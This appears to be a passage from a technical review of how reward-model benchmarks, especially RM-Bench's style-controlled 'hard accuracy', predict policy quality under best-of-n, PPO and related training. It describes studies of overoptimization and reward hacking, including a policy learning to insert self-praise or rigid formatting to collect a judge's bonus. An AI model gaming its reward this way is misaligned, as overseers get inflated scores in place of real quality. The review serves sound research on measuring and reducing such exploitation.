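One result appears to support style-controlled comparisons. Wen and colleagues measured accuracy on each RewardBench prompt category and checked how well it predicted the policies' results on ordinary chat prompts. The table gives the Spearman coefficients.

| Prompts used to measure accuracy | Best-of-n results on chat | PPO results on chat |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 0.529 | 0.349 |
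| Harder chat | 0.682 | 0.500 |
| Code | 0.573 | 0.441 |
| Math | 0.557 | 0.192 |
| Safety | 0.657 | 0.611 |

RewardBench's harder chat set includes the adversarial LLMBar pairs, which resemble RM-Bench's hard comparisons because the wrong answer looks better on the surface. The LLMBar pairs are not style-controlled, though, because the two answers differ in content as well as polish.

More importantly, Wen and colleagues kept only the prompts from those pairs and sampled new answers, so the adversarial answers were not part of the experiment. The result therefore shows only that harder chat prompts were more informative than ordinary ones. Safety prompts predicted PPO's chat results better still, which suggests that ordinary chat prompts are a poor way to tell these reward models apart.

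How well accuracy predicted policy quality also depended on the quality of the answers in each pair. Wen and colleagues had a gold model rank many answers to each prompt, then built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. The most predictive pairs for best-of-n paired a middling answer with a poor one, while the most predictive for PPO paired a very good answer with a middling one. The researchers think this is because PPO pushes the policy further toward answers that the gold model ranks highly, so the reward model's judgment of good answers matters more. RM-Bench's pairs of a correct GPT-4o answer and a subtly wrong one may be closer to what PPO needs, but nobody has tested this.

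The experiment is also somewhat reassuring about RM-Bench's use of GPT-4o's answers instead of the policy's own. For best-of-n, accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of 0.644, lower than accuracy on answers from three other models (0.680 to 0.703). For PPO, accuracy on the policy's own answers had the highest correlation, 0.648, but accuracy on Qwen2-7B's answers was close, at 0.603.

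Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. It also made the result depend less on which answers were sampled. With the total number of answers held constant, adding answers per prompt generally helped more than adding prompts. But ranking five answers takes more human comparisons than ranking two. With a fixed annotation budget, extra answers still helped predict best-of-n results, though the benefit soon faded. They made no significant difference for PPO.

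### What accuracy should mean if errors are random

Wen and colleagues compare their results with a simple model of a reward model's errors:

$$r = r^{*} + z$$

Here r is the proxy's score, r* is the gold reward, and z is random noise unrelated to quality. Both r* and z are normally distributed, with standard deviations σᵣ and σ respectively. Choosing the answer with the highest r therefore selects partly for quality and partly for high z. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it.

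Everything in this model depends on the correlation between the proxy's score and the gold reward:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_r}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2}}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

Accuracy is the probability that two answers' difference in proxy score has the same sign as their difference in gold reward. Wen and colleagues calculated it numerically, but the second formula gives it exactly, since the two differences are normal variables with mean zero and correlation ρ.

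If a proxy's noise varies as much as the gold reward, with both standard deviations equal to 1, then ρ is 0.71 and accuracy is 75%. In best-of-16 sampling, the chosen answer's proxy score is on average 2.50 above the mean. Half of this, 1.25, is gold reward and the other half is noise. Choosing by the gold reward would gain 1.77, so the proxy achieves 71% of the possible gain.

These two percentages measure different things. The share of the apparent gain that is real is ρ², which Wen and colleagues use as their measure of overoptimization. The share of the possible gain that the proxy achieves is ρ, which corresponds to the normalized drop ratio. Neither depends on n. The formulas give these values:

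| Accuracy | Share of the apparent gain that is real (ρ²) | Share of the possible gain achieved (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 31% |
| 70% | 35% | 59% |
| 75% | 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 65% | 81% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

If the model were right, two reward models with the same accuracy would give the same gain, so a developer would need to know only their accuracy. The true reward would also never fall as n grows.

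The data differ from the model's predictions on both points. In best-of-n sampling, some gold-proxy pairs are far from the predicted curve. When the gold reward was the reward model trained on unflipped labels, the gold score hardly fell as n grew. When it was the reward model trained with 15% of labels flipped, the gold score fell noticeably for nearly all the proxies, including some about as accurate as those in the first case. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to more complex forms of Goodhart's law. A proxy's errors may be concentrated among the answers it scores highest, which are rare in a test set but are the ones that best-of-n selects.

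### Random label flips are a poor stand-in for style bias

Random label flips are equally likely to affect any pair, whatever the style of the two answers. If longer answers win 60% of comparisons, flipping 15% of the labels lowers that to 57%. The flips therefore weaken the link between length and winning. They don't produce a reward model that is good at judging content but also overrates length, which is the kind RM-Bench is designed to detect.

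Wen and colleagues also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in their training data, so their reward models had less opportunity to learn a length bias. Any remaining bias, perhaps from the shared starting model, would probably be similar in all ten models. The gold model would then reward the same style as the proxies, and that style would be counted as quality in the results.

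Whether a reward model's errors are random or come from a preference for style matters more for PPO than for best-of-n sampling. If z is a normally distributed style bonus that varies from answer to answer independently of quality, the numbers in the table still hold for best-of-n, because the policy's answers don't change. Under PPO, the policy can learn to use the favored style in every answer, but it can't learn to exploit errors that vary randomly between answers. Two reward models with 75% accuracy could therefore do equally well in best-of-n sampling and very differently in PPO.

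So the correlation of 0.640 for PPO is weak evidence on whether hard accuracy is a better predictor than ordinary accuracy. A more relevant experiment would train one reward model with labels flipped only where the plainer answer had won and a second with the same number flipped at random, then compare the resulting policies under a gold reward that ignores style.

### Correct math answers as the true reward

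In math, whether the final answer is correct can serve as a true reward that style doesn't affect. Kim and colleagues used this to compare 16 ways of testing reward models, including RM-Bench's format. They tested 14 public reward models, five of which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. The policies were MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, a math model, and Llama 3 8B Instruct.

For each of 500 competition problems, the policy wrote 1,024 answers and each reward model chose the best of n, for values of n up to 1,024. The researchers summarized the loss in one number:

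$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

The curve f shows the improvement when best-of-n sampling selects responses by the true reward, and g shows the improvement when it selects them by the tested reward model's scores. The variable x measures how far best-of-n sampling has moved from the original policy, and k is the largest value of x. A γ of 0 means that selecting with the reward model achieved all of the possible improvement, and a γ of 1 means that it achieved almost none. With the Mistral-based policy, γ ranged from 0.42 to 0.99.

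The table compares four of the tests using that policy. The overoptimization column shows absolute correlations, calculated from the published r² values. The last two columns are new calculations from the published scores, covering 14 reward models for best-of-64 and 10 for PPO.

| Answers in the test | Scoring | Overoptimization (γ) | Best-of-64 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench's math pairs | One comparison | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
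| RM-Bench format: three styles of one correct and one wrong answer | Average of nine comparisons | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Three correct and three wrong answers from various models | Average of nine comparisons | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| The same six answers | All nine comparisons must be right | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.86 |

RM-Bench's format did much better than RewardBench's math pairs, which supports part of the claim by Liu, Yao and colleagues. But using answers from various models did better still, with the same number of comparisons. Kim and colleagues argue that three restyled versions of one answer contain the same reasoning and mistake, so the extra versions add little to the test. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, which introduced the earlier benchmark RewardMATH, also favored comparing one correct answer with several wrong ones.

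The PPO correlations are less certain than they look because the ten policies performed similarly after PPO. They solved between 26.0% and 30.2% of the problems, a range of only about two standard errors for a test of 500 problems. Removing the two reward models that scored lowest on RM-Bench's format also lowers the correlation for that format from 0.64 to 0.32, though it lowers the correlation for answers from various models only from 0.91 to 0.86.

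Kim and colleagues compared the full RM-Bench average with the average of its same-style comparisons alone, but did not calculate hard accuracy. The r² with γ was 0.34 for the same-style comparisons and 0.41 for the full average. Adding the easy and hard comparisons therefore raised r² slightly, perhaps only because nine comparisons give a steadier average than three. Kim and colleagues conclude that style variation doesn't make a benchmark more reliable. That conclusion seems premature, because an average can hide what the hard comparisons contribute. In their version of the format, the concise and detailed wrong answers were also fairly similar in length, which weakens the contrast in style.

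RewardBench's math pairs resemble hard comparisons in that the wrong answer is usually longer. The correct answers are human solutions averaging 219 tokens, and the wrong ones come from a version of GPT-4 without preference training. A small OpenAssistant reward model got 95.1% of these pairs right, but its accuracy fell to 20.2% when Kim and colleagues replaced the human solutions with longer ones written by GPT-4o and kept the wrong answers. Its original score seems to have come mostly from a preference for short answers. It was also the worst of the 14 reward models at best-of-64 on these problems with both policies, so a high score on pairs with a longer wrong answer can be badly misleading.

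Kim and colleagues also tested code and safety, using nine reward models and best-of-16 sampling. On safety, RM-Bench scores had a strong negative correlation with how often the policy correctly refused or complied. This is weak evidence against RM-Bench, because the test had only about 200 prompts and they say that using GPT-4o-mini to classify the answers made the results unstable.

### More accurate reward models that trained worse policies

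*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best policies came from reward models of intermediate accuracy, not the most accurate ones. This held for reward models that judged relevance, factuality and completeness. The researchers used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older language model, to give long answers to factual questions. They varied how long they trained the reward models, which produced accuracies of 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness.

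The main problem is that the judges used as the true reward were no more accurate than the best reward models in the test. Their accuracies were 69.6% for relevance, 77.8% for factuality and 70.9% for completeness, so a policy could score lower because the judge was wrong. The researchers also list only one random seed for PPO, and choosing the best result from many runs favors lucky ones. The result gives reason to doubt that higher accuracy always helps, but it doesn't show that moderate accuracy is best. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? (2025)*, a theoretical paper, starts from similar evidence and examines what accuracy doesn't measure.

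Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a similar reversal in creative writing with newer models. Their gold reward was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes. It agreed with the votes 79% of the time. They used its predictions to train smaller judges, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. "Answer-Only" judges learned to give a verdict immediately, and "Thinking" judges learned to reason first.

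The study then used the judges to train policies through online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories for the judge to compare. This is closer to PPO than DPO on a fixed set of answers is, because the judge has to assess the policy's output as it changes. The study did not test PPO or best-of-n sampling.

Thinking judges agreed with the gold model more often than Answer-Only judges at every size. But Answer-Only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons, based on each policy's peak rating by the gold model. The average lead was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. In a separate test of one Thinking judge saved at several points in its training, the version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the later version with 82.3%.

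One run shows overoptimization clearly. Between steps 320 and 460, a policy's rating by its own Thinking judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its rating by the gold model fell from 803 to 501. The two scales are separate, so only the directions are comparable. Overoptimization was less severe with Answer-Only judges, whose policies lost an average of 60 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 130 for Thinking judges.

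The gold model may have been biased toward the Answer-Only judges, because it was also an Answer-Only model, trained in the same way. When a different, larger Qwen3 model compared the policies' stories, it chose those from the Answer-Only policies in only 42 of 80 cases, which is consistent with no difference. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the Answer-Only policy at its peak began with the same line. The gold model still rated that policy highly, perhaps because it compared stories two at a time, which does not reveal repetition across the whole set.

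## Experiments that raise hard accuracy and then train a policy

Two studies reduced a reward model's bias toward style, optimized policies with it and compared them with policies optimized with an ordinary reward model. In both, the less biased reward model led to shorter answers. In one, the policies also did better on several tests, while in the other the quality of the answers hardly changed. The reward models whose hard accuracy rose most have no policy results.

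Correlations across reward models are hard to interpret because the models differ in many ways at once. In the RewardBench 2 data, for example, lineage accounted for most of the negative correlation with PPO results. An experiment that changes only a reward model's bias, and keeps its starting model, data and policy training the same, rules out most such explanations. It can therefore be informative even with only two reward models, which are too few for a meaningful correlation.

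This only works if debiasing shrinks the bonus for style and changes nothing else, which normal accuracy can partially check. In that case, hard accuracy should rise, easy accuracy should fall and normal accuracy should stay about the same. If normal accuracy changes too, the reward model has probably become better or worse at judging content, and any change in the policy could come from that.

### PPO with a reward model trained to ignore length

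Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) introduced DIR in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*. DIR penalizes a reward model during training if a small classifier can tell from the model's internal state which of two answers is longer. They used DIR to train a reward model from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the Skywork team's preference data. They then ran PPO on 20,000 general prompts with two starting policies, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a Llama 3 8B model that had learned only to imitate example answers.

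The Skywork team's released reward model is the closest to an untreated control. It has the same starting model and preference data, but the Skywork team trained it with its own settings, so the comparison may also reflect differences in those settings.

The change in bias was mild. On RM-Bench, the correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.533 for an ordinary reward model and 0.468 for the DIR one. The DIR model's hard accuracy seems to have been no higher than about 48. The before and after are clearer in a separate experiment on different preference data, where DIR raised hard accuracy from 39.9 to 44.3, while normal accuracy went from 72.8 to 72.4 and easy accuracy from 89.0 to 88.7. This looks like a small reduction in style bias with little other change, but Li and colleagues report no policy trained with that reward model.

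The table compares the PPO policies trained with the Skywork and DIR reward models.

| Outcome | Llama 3.1 policy, Skywork | Llama 3.1 policy, DIR | Llama 3 policy, Skywork | Llama 3 policy, DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine capability tests | 63.3 | 66.2 | 56.9 | 59.3 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 70.1 | 78.0 | 45.1 | 52.3 |
| MT-Bench, win rate over the starting policy | 51.3 | 56.9 | 49.4 | 56.3 |
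| AlpacaEval, ordinary win rate | 29.4 | 31.3 | 10.2 | 9.5 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled win rate | 13.2 | 19.7 | 3.9 | 5.5 |

On AlpacaEval, the benefit of DIR depends on length control. The ordinary win rates, which favor long answers, differ by less than 2 points in either direction, which is within sampling error for 805 prompts. With length control, the DIR policy leads by 6.5 points for Llama 3.1 and by 1.5 for Llama 3.

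The MT-Bench result is weaker than it looks because the sample is small. All the win rates are multiples of 1/160, which fits the test's 80 two-turn questions, so each win rate has a standard error of about 4 points. With Llama 3.1, the DIR policy leads the Skywork policy by only nine verdicts.

On Arena-Hard, the Llama 3.1 policy trained with DIR won 54.3% of comparisons with the baseline, and its answers averaged 679 tokens, compared with 754 for the baseline. The win rate is not corrected for style, and the judge is told to consider whether an answer is concise, so some of the wins may be due to brevity.

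The capability tests are better evidence of whether the answers improved, because they don't depend on a judge's taste. The DIR policies lead by 2.9 and 2.3 points on average, well above the half-point shift that Ivison and colleagues' results suggest would come from repeating a PPO run. But IFEval, RACE (reading comprehension) and TriviaQA (trivia questions) account for 88% of the lead with Llama 3.1.

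The starting policy scored 32.6 on TriviaQA, and the policies trained from it scored between 30.6 and 55.9, depending on the reward model. PPO on 20,000 general prompts is unlikely to teach a policy that many facts, so the scores may mostly reflect how each policy formats a short answer. RACE scores vary almost as much. Without TriviaQA and RACE, the DIR policy's lead falls to 1.6 points with Llama 3.1 but rises to 2.8 with Llama 3.

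The most convincing result is on IFEval, where a program checks the answers. The DIR policy beats the Skywork policy by 7.9 points when trained from one starting policy and by 7.2 from the other. A plausible reason is that many of the instructions limit length or format, and a policy that pads its answers will break them more often.

It is less clear whether the reduction in style bias caused these gains. Another debiased reward model in the study, built with the PoE method, averaged 68.99 on RM-Bench, compared with 69.35 for DIR. Yet the Llama 3.1 policy trained with it averaged only 63.1 on the capability tests, slightly below the Skywork policy and 3 points below the DIR one. Either DIR changed something that RM-Bench barely measures, or the results of single PPO runs vary more than expected. Li and colleagues report one figure per policy, without error bars, so we can't tell which.

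### Editing only the final layer

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits only the weights of a reward model's final layer. The method finds how attributes such as length, confidence and flattery appear in the model's internal state, then adjusts those weights so that the attributes affect the score less. The original and edited models therefore don't differ in data or training settings.

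Across five reward models, the edits raised average hard accuracy from 52.5 to 60.8. The paper doesn't report normal or easy accuracy, but the method accepts only edits that lower accuracy on held-out preference pairs by at most 2 points.

For the policy experiments, Liu, Miao and colleagues used one of the five reward models, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The policies were Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, so the reward model came from a different model family than either policy. The researchers tested best-of-n sampling with 16, 64 and 256 answers, and reinforcement learning with GRPO. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the answers from 1 to 10 and separately marked those that were needlessly long.

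In best-of-n sampling, the original and edited reward models chose from the same answers, so any difference in the chosen answers comes from the reward models. With the full set of edits, the chosen answers were about 14% shorter on average across the six combinations of policy and n. The share that the judge marked as too long fell by 6 to 15 percentage points. Quality rose in all six combinations, but only by 0.01 to 0.23 points.

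The GRPO results are similar:

| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Needlessly long | Mean words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (starting policy) | 4.24 | 53% | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None (starting policy) | 3.85 | 66% | 301 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 318 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 291 |

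Training with the original reward model made Qwen3-4B's answers 57 words longer and barely improved them, while training with the edited one added only 11 words. Each policy's share of needlessly long answers was 15 or 16 points lower with the edited reward model than with the original, which is more than two standard errors for a test of 100 prompts.

The gain in quality is much less certain. It is 0.24 points for Qwen3-4B and slightly negative for Llama 3.2 3B. If the gap between two answers to the same prompt has a standard deviation of about 2 points, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.2, so neither result is distinguishable from zero. Each combination of policy and reward model also had only one GRPO run.

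Liu, Miao and colleagues told the judge not to give credit for length, formatting or a confident tone, which makes it less likely to share the original reward model's bias. But their rating scale lists padding as a flaw that can limit an answer to a middling score, so an answer could gain in "quality" just by losing its padding, without becoming more accurate. The results are good evidence that answers became shorter with no visible loss of quality, but not that they were better reasoned or had fewer errors.

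They also can't be tied to a particular gain in hard accuracy, because the method chooses different edits for each dataset. With the edits chosen for RM-Bench, the Mistral model's hard accuracy rose from 44.6% to 55.4%. The policy experiments appear to use edits chosen for Chatbot Arena prompts, and the paper doesn't report that version's hard accuracy. It does report that version's accuracy on 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs in which voters preferred the shorter answer even though the longer one had at least as much Markdown, which rose from 20.3% to 56.1%.

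The edits may also have changed more than a preference for length and Markdown. The attributes include flattery, and the share of flattering answers fell from 8% to 4% for Qwen3-4B and from 11% to 3% for Llama 3.2 3B. For a different reward model, the top-ranked edit for RM-Bench was the one against flattery. That edit alone raised hard accuracy by 4.4 points, so hard accuracy can evidently rise through edits that are not aimed at length or formatting.

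Some edits may also make the reward model penalize an attribute instead of ignoring it. When the researchers edited the Mistral model just enough to remove the correlation between its score and the chosen attribute, its accuracy on the Chatbot Arena pairs rose by 21.5 points. The stronger edit that the method selected raised accuracy by 31.4 points, which suggests that this edit introduced a penalty. Such a penalty helps on pairs selected because the plainer answer won, but it would hurt where the longer answer is better.

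### The cost to easy accuracy

The largest gains in hard accuracy come with losses on easy comparisons. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues estimated how each training pair affects a reward model's errors on RM-Bench, then reweighted the pairs and retrained the model. They tried a coarse target, based on overall easy, normal and hard results, and a finer one that treats each domain separately. They also quote results for SteerRM, a method that suppresses a reward model's internal features for Markdown. The table gives the changes in percentage points, along with those from the DIR experiment, which used different preference data.

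| Method | Hard | Normal | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIR | +4.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Patterning, coarse target | +14.2 | −1.5 | −14.0 |
| Patterning, finer target | +10.2 | +0.6 | −5.6 |
| SteerRM, best result in its main setup | +10.3 | −0.2 | −5.5 |

Normal accuracy barely changes in any row, so these methods seem to shrink the style bonus without making the reward models much better at detecting errors. A small reduction in the bonus may lower easy accuracy only slightly because the correct answer usually wins easy comparisons by a wide margin, but a larger reduction starts to reverse some of those results.

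With the coarse target, hard accuracy on chat rose from 29.9 to 65.9 and easy accuracy fell from 90.5 to 65.5. The two are now almost equal, as they should be for a reward model whose accuracy doesn't depend on which answer has the more elaborate style. Normal accuracy on chat rose by 1.1 points.

The same reweighting made the reward model much worse on safety. On harmless prompts that only sound dangerous, easy accuracy fell from 96.3 to 52.2, so the reward model scored a plainer refusal above a more elaborate helpful answer almost half the time. Normal accuracy also fell, from 92.2 to 75.4, so the reweighting changed more than the model's response to style. Wang and colleagues traced much of the problem to a small group of training pairs in which a short refusal was the rejected response. Reducing the weight of pairs in which the longer answer was preferred also reduces the influence of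 examples that teach a reward model not to favor needless refusals.

A policy trained with this reward model might refuse more harmless requests, even though hard accuracy improved by 14 points. This is a guess, because Wang and colleagues tested their reward models on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 but did not train policies with them. The 14-point gain may also overstate the improvement, because they used RM-Bench to choose the weights. On RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 1.4 points with the coarse target and by 4.3 with the finer one.

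One baseline in the DIR study suggests that reducing the reward for length without improving anything else can hurt a policy on tasks where style hardly matters, though it doesn't always do so. The baseline subtracts an amount proportional to the answer's length from the reward during PPO, which should raise hard accuracy but can't help a reward model recognize errors. With Llama 3.1, the resulting policy averaged 61.4 on the nine capability tests, below the starting policy's 62.8, and its GSM8K score fell from 83.9 to 76.0. With Llama 3, the penalty did no such harm, and the policy scored slightly above its starting point.

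DIR allows a more direct study of the trade-off because a single setting, λ, controls how strongly it penalizes information about length. Raising λ from 1 to 10 raised hard accuracy to 64.4, over 16 points above the next-best method in the comparison, but easy accuracy was only 74.9 and accuracy on RewardBench dropped sharply. Li and colleagues chose λ = 1 for their main experiments because it did best on RewardBench, although λ = 10 had the highest hard accuracy and the highest RM-Bench average.

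Two versions of an otherwise identical reward model therefore rank in opposite order on the two benchmarks. Running PPO with both versions over several seeds would directly test which one produces the better policy, but the study gives no policy results for λ = 10.

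## Why accuracy on fixed pairs can miss what optimization rewards

Hard accuracy measures how well a reward model ranks a fixed set of answers, most of them written by GPT-4o. The reward model's effect on a policy also depends on which answers that policy writes and how far apart the reward model scores them. Theory suggests that hard accuracy matters in proportion to how much the policy can vary its style. It also suggests that some ranking errors do no harm, and that a policy can still learn very slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model.

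### Why a bonus for style is easy to exploit

The best theoretical case for hard accuracy is that style is usually easier for a policy to change than correctness. A policy can add headings, bullet points and extra sentences to almost any answer without any more knowledge of the subject. To give more correct answers, it needs facts or reasoning skills that it may not have. If a reward model gives higher scores for both, training should usually increase these style features first.

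In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested how much the ease of exploiting a bias matters. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction following and on health questions. The reward was a judge model's ordinary score plus a 0.5 bonus for one irrelevant feature, which could be particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a rigid output format.

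The bonus was the same size in all eight runs, but the policy learned to exploit it in only six, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. In the other two, perhaps the feature was too rare in the policy's answers for training to reinforce it. When the researchers prompted Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it produced the rigid format in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%. The rigid format also spread more slowly than the other features once the policy had started to exploit it.

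Any chat model can easily produce ordinary headings and padding, so a bonus for them should be among the easiest to exploit. The policy trained with the bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on HealthBench, a test of health advice, compared with 47.4 after training without a bonus. But the harm from a bonus also depends on the policy, and hard accuracy measures only the reward model.

### A small model of substance and style

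The model below is an original illustration, with numbers chosen for convenience. It extends the noise model r = r* + z by treating style separately:

$$\text{reward} = a \cdot \text{substance} + b \cdot \text{style} + \text{noise}$$

Suppose a policy writes many answers to the same prompt. Their substance has a variance of 1, their style varies independently with a standard deviation of s, and the noise has a variance of 0.5. All three are normally distributed.

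In every test pair, the correct answer has one more unit of substance than the wrong one. In a hard comparison, the wrong answer also has one more unit of style. The difference between the two noise terms has variance 1, so normal accuracy is Φ(a), hard accuracy is Φ(a − b) and easy accuracy is Φ(a + b), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

As in the simpler noise model, the gain from best-of-16 sampling is 1.77 times the correlation between the reward and what it should measure, here substance. That correlation is now

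$$\rho = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2 s^2 + 0.5}}$$

The table compares three reward models. Model A scores substance accurately and ignores style, model B scores substance just as accurately but adds a large bonus for style, and model C ignores style but scores substance poorly.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (weight on substance) | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| b (weight on style) | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
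| Normal accuracy | 84% | 84% | 62% |
| Hard accuracy | 84% | 31% | 62% |
| Average of easy, normal and hard | 84% | 71% | 62% |
| Gain if all answers share one style (s = 0) | 1.44 | 1.44 | 0.69 |
| Gain if s = 1 | 1.44 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Gain if s = 3 | 1.44 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Model C's hard accuracy is 31 points higher than model B's. But B gives more than twice C's gain when the answers all share one style, because its style bonus is then the same for every answer. C gives the larger gain when style varies a lot. The gains are equal at s ≈ 1.5 for every n, because n changes both by the same factor.

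Hard accuracy matters in proportion to how much the policy's style can vary, which no benchmark of fixed answers measures. It is a safer guide for choosing between reward models with the same normal accuracy, because the one with higher hard accuracy is at least as good for every policy.

We can use the same formulas to estimate a and b for a real reward model. For Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the 2024 leader, the normal accuracy of 74.7% implies that a is about 0.67. The hard accuracy implies that b is 0.75, but the easy accuracy implies 0.56, so the formulas fit this reward model only roughly. If b is 0.66, the style bonus would reduce the best-of-n gain by 17% at s = 1 and by 56% at s = 3.

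This result depends heavily on the assumption that style and substance are independent. If they are correlated at 0.3 among the policy's answers, perhaps because fuller answers tend to be better, model B's style bonus helps it select answers with more substance. B then stays ahead of C until s reaches about 6.3 instead of 1.5. A style bonus can therefore be fairly harmless in best-of-n sampling even when hard accuracy is very low.

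### How PPO differs from best-of-n sampling

If PPO could only change how often the policy gives each of its existing answers, the reward models that work best with best-of-n sampling would also work best with PPO. For a given amount of drift from the starting policy, the gain in substance would again be proportional to ρ.

But PPO can also move the policy outside its original range, so the initial value of s understates how far the policy can change its style. Improvements in substance probably run out sooner. Any link between length and quality may disappear once the policy pads its answers, because the extra length no longer comes from added substance.

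PPO also can't exploit random noise the way it can exploit a style bonus. This helps model C, whose main weakness is noise, so in theory hard accuracy should matter more for PPO than for best-of-n sampling.

PPO may expose reward model flaws that best-of-n sampling doesn't. In one experiment in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models performed similarly in best-of-n sampling, but the policies trained with two of them quickly got worse under PPO. The experiment doesn't show that style was the cause.

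Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, studied how reinforcement learning shifts style by editing a reward model to raise or lower its scores for headings and bold type, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. They then continued training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with each edited version, using RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO.

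According to the theory they tested, a feature's average changes in proportion to its covariance with the change in reward, measured across the policy's own answers to each prompt. In the small model, the reward has covariance *a* with substance and *bs*² with style. Early in training, model B would therefore add 1.5*s*² units of style for each unit of substance, which is about 0.4 units at *s* = 0.5 and 13.5 at *s* = 3.

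The covariance explained 82% of the changes in headings, list markers and length after 200 steps. The researchers also forecast these changes from how much the score fell when they deleted a feature and left the rest of the answer alone, which is close to what style-controlled pairs measure. These deletion forecasts explained 50% of the changes. Both methods correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which the forecast was consistent, but the deletion forecasts explained only 7% of the change in length, compared with 84% for the covariance.

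How much a reward model rewards a feature evidently isn't enough to predict how much of it the policy will produce. The main reason is that longer answers containing headings also gained reward, beyond the value of the headings themselves. The comparison is still a little unfair to style-controlled pairs, because the deletion tests didn't cover length and RM-Bench does vary it.

Forecasts of quality also quickly became inaccurate. Wang, Zhang and colleagues predicted how each edit would change the gap between the reward used in training and a gold reward from two stronger reward models. Their ranking of six edits had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the results over steps 20 to 30, but −0.77 over steps 160 to 200. A measurement taken on the starting policy can stop being useful once training has changed the policy, and the same may be true of hard accuracy.

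Style and quality can increase together, though. When the researchers replaced the original reward model with three better ones, in every case the policies used more formatting and wrote longer answers, and the gold reward rose early in training.

### Accurate rankings with small gaps

Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two scores. The size doesn't matter for best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring answer however small its lead. A reward model that ranks every answer correctly is therefore optimal for this method.

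PPO and similar methods do use the gap. They make an answer more likely according to how far its reward exceeds the policy's average. If the likely answers all have nearly the same reward, none of them is far above average and the policy hardly changes. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues measure this separation by the reward variance:

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

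Here y and y′ are two answers that the policy π generates independently for the prompt x. Suppose a policy has three equally likely answers. One reward model scores them 0, 0.5 and 1, and another scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Both models rank the answers identically, but the reward variance is 2,500 times as large under the first.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3. In the example, this minimum time is about 14 times longer with the second set of scores. The result applies to raising the true reward as well as the reward model's own score, so training with a perfectly accurate reward model can improve a policy arbitrarily slowly. Training can also be fast with an almost completely inaccurate reward model, if it gives a high score to one good answer and the same low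 score to everything else.

Multiplying all the scores by 50 would fix the toy example. To rule out such differences in scale, Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on the same scale. Low reward variance then means that a reward model separates the policy's likely answers less well than it separates other answers. Simply rescaling the rewards did not change the pattern in their preliminary tests, and it also amplifies noise.

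Their main experiment used Pythia-2.8B as the policy, RLOO for training and the public reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and other models' answers. They made a sixth, artificial one by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing its rankings. The table includes four of the six.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
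|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass over the prompts, reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 for accuracy on other models' answers. An average of accuracy and variance had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

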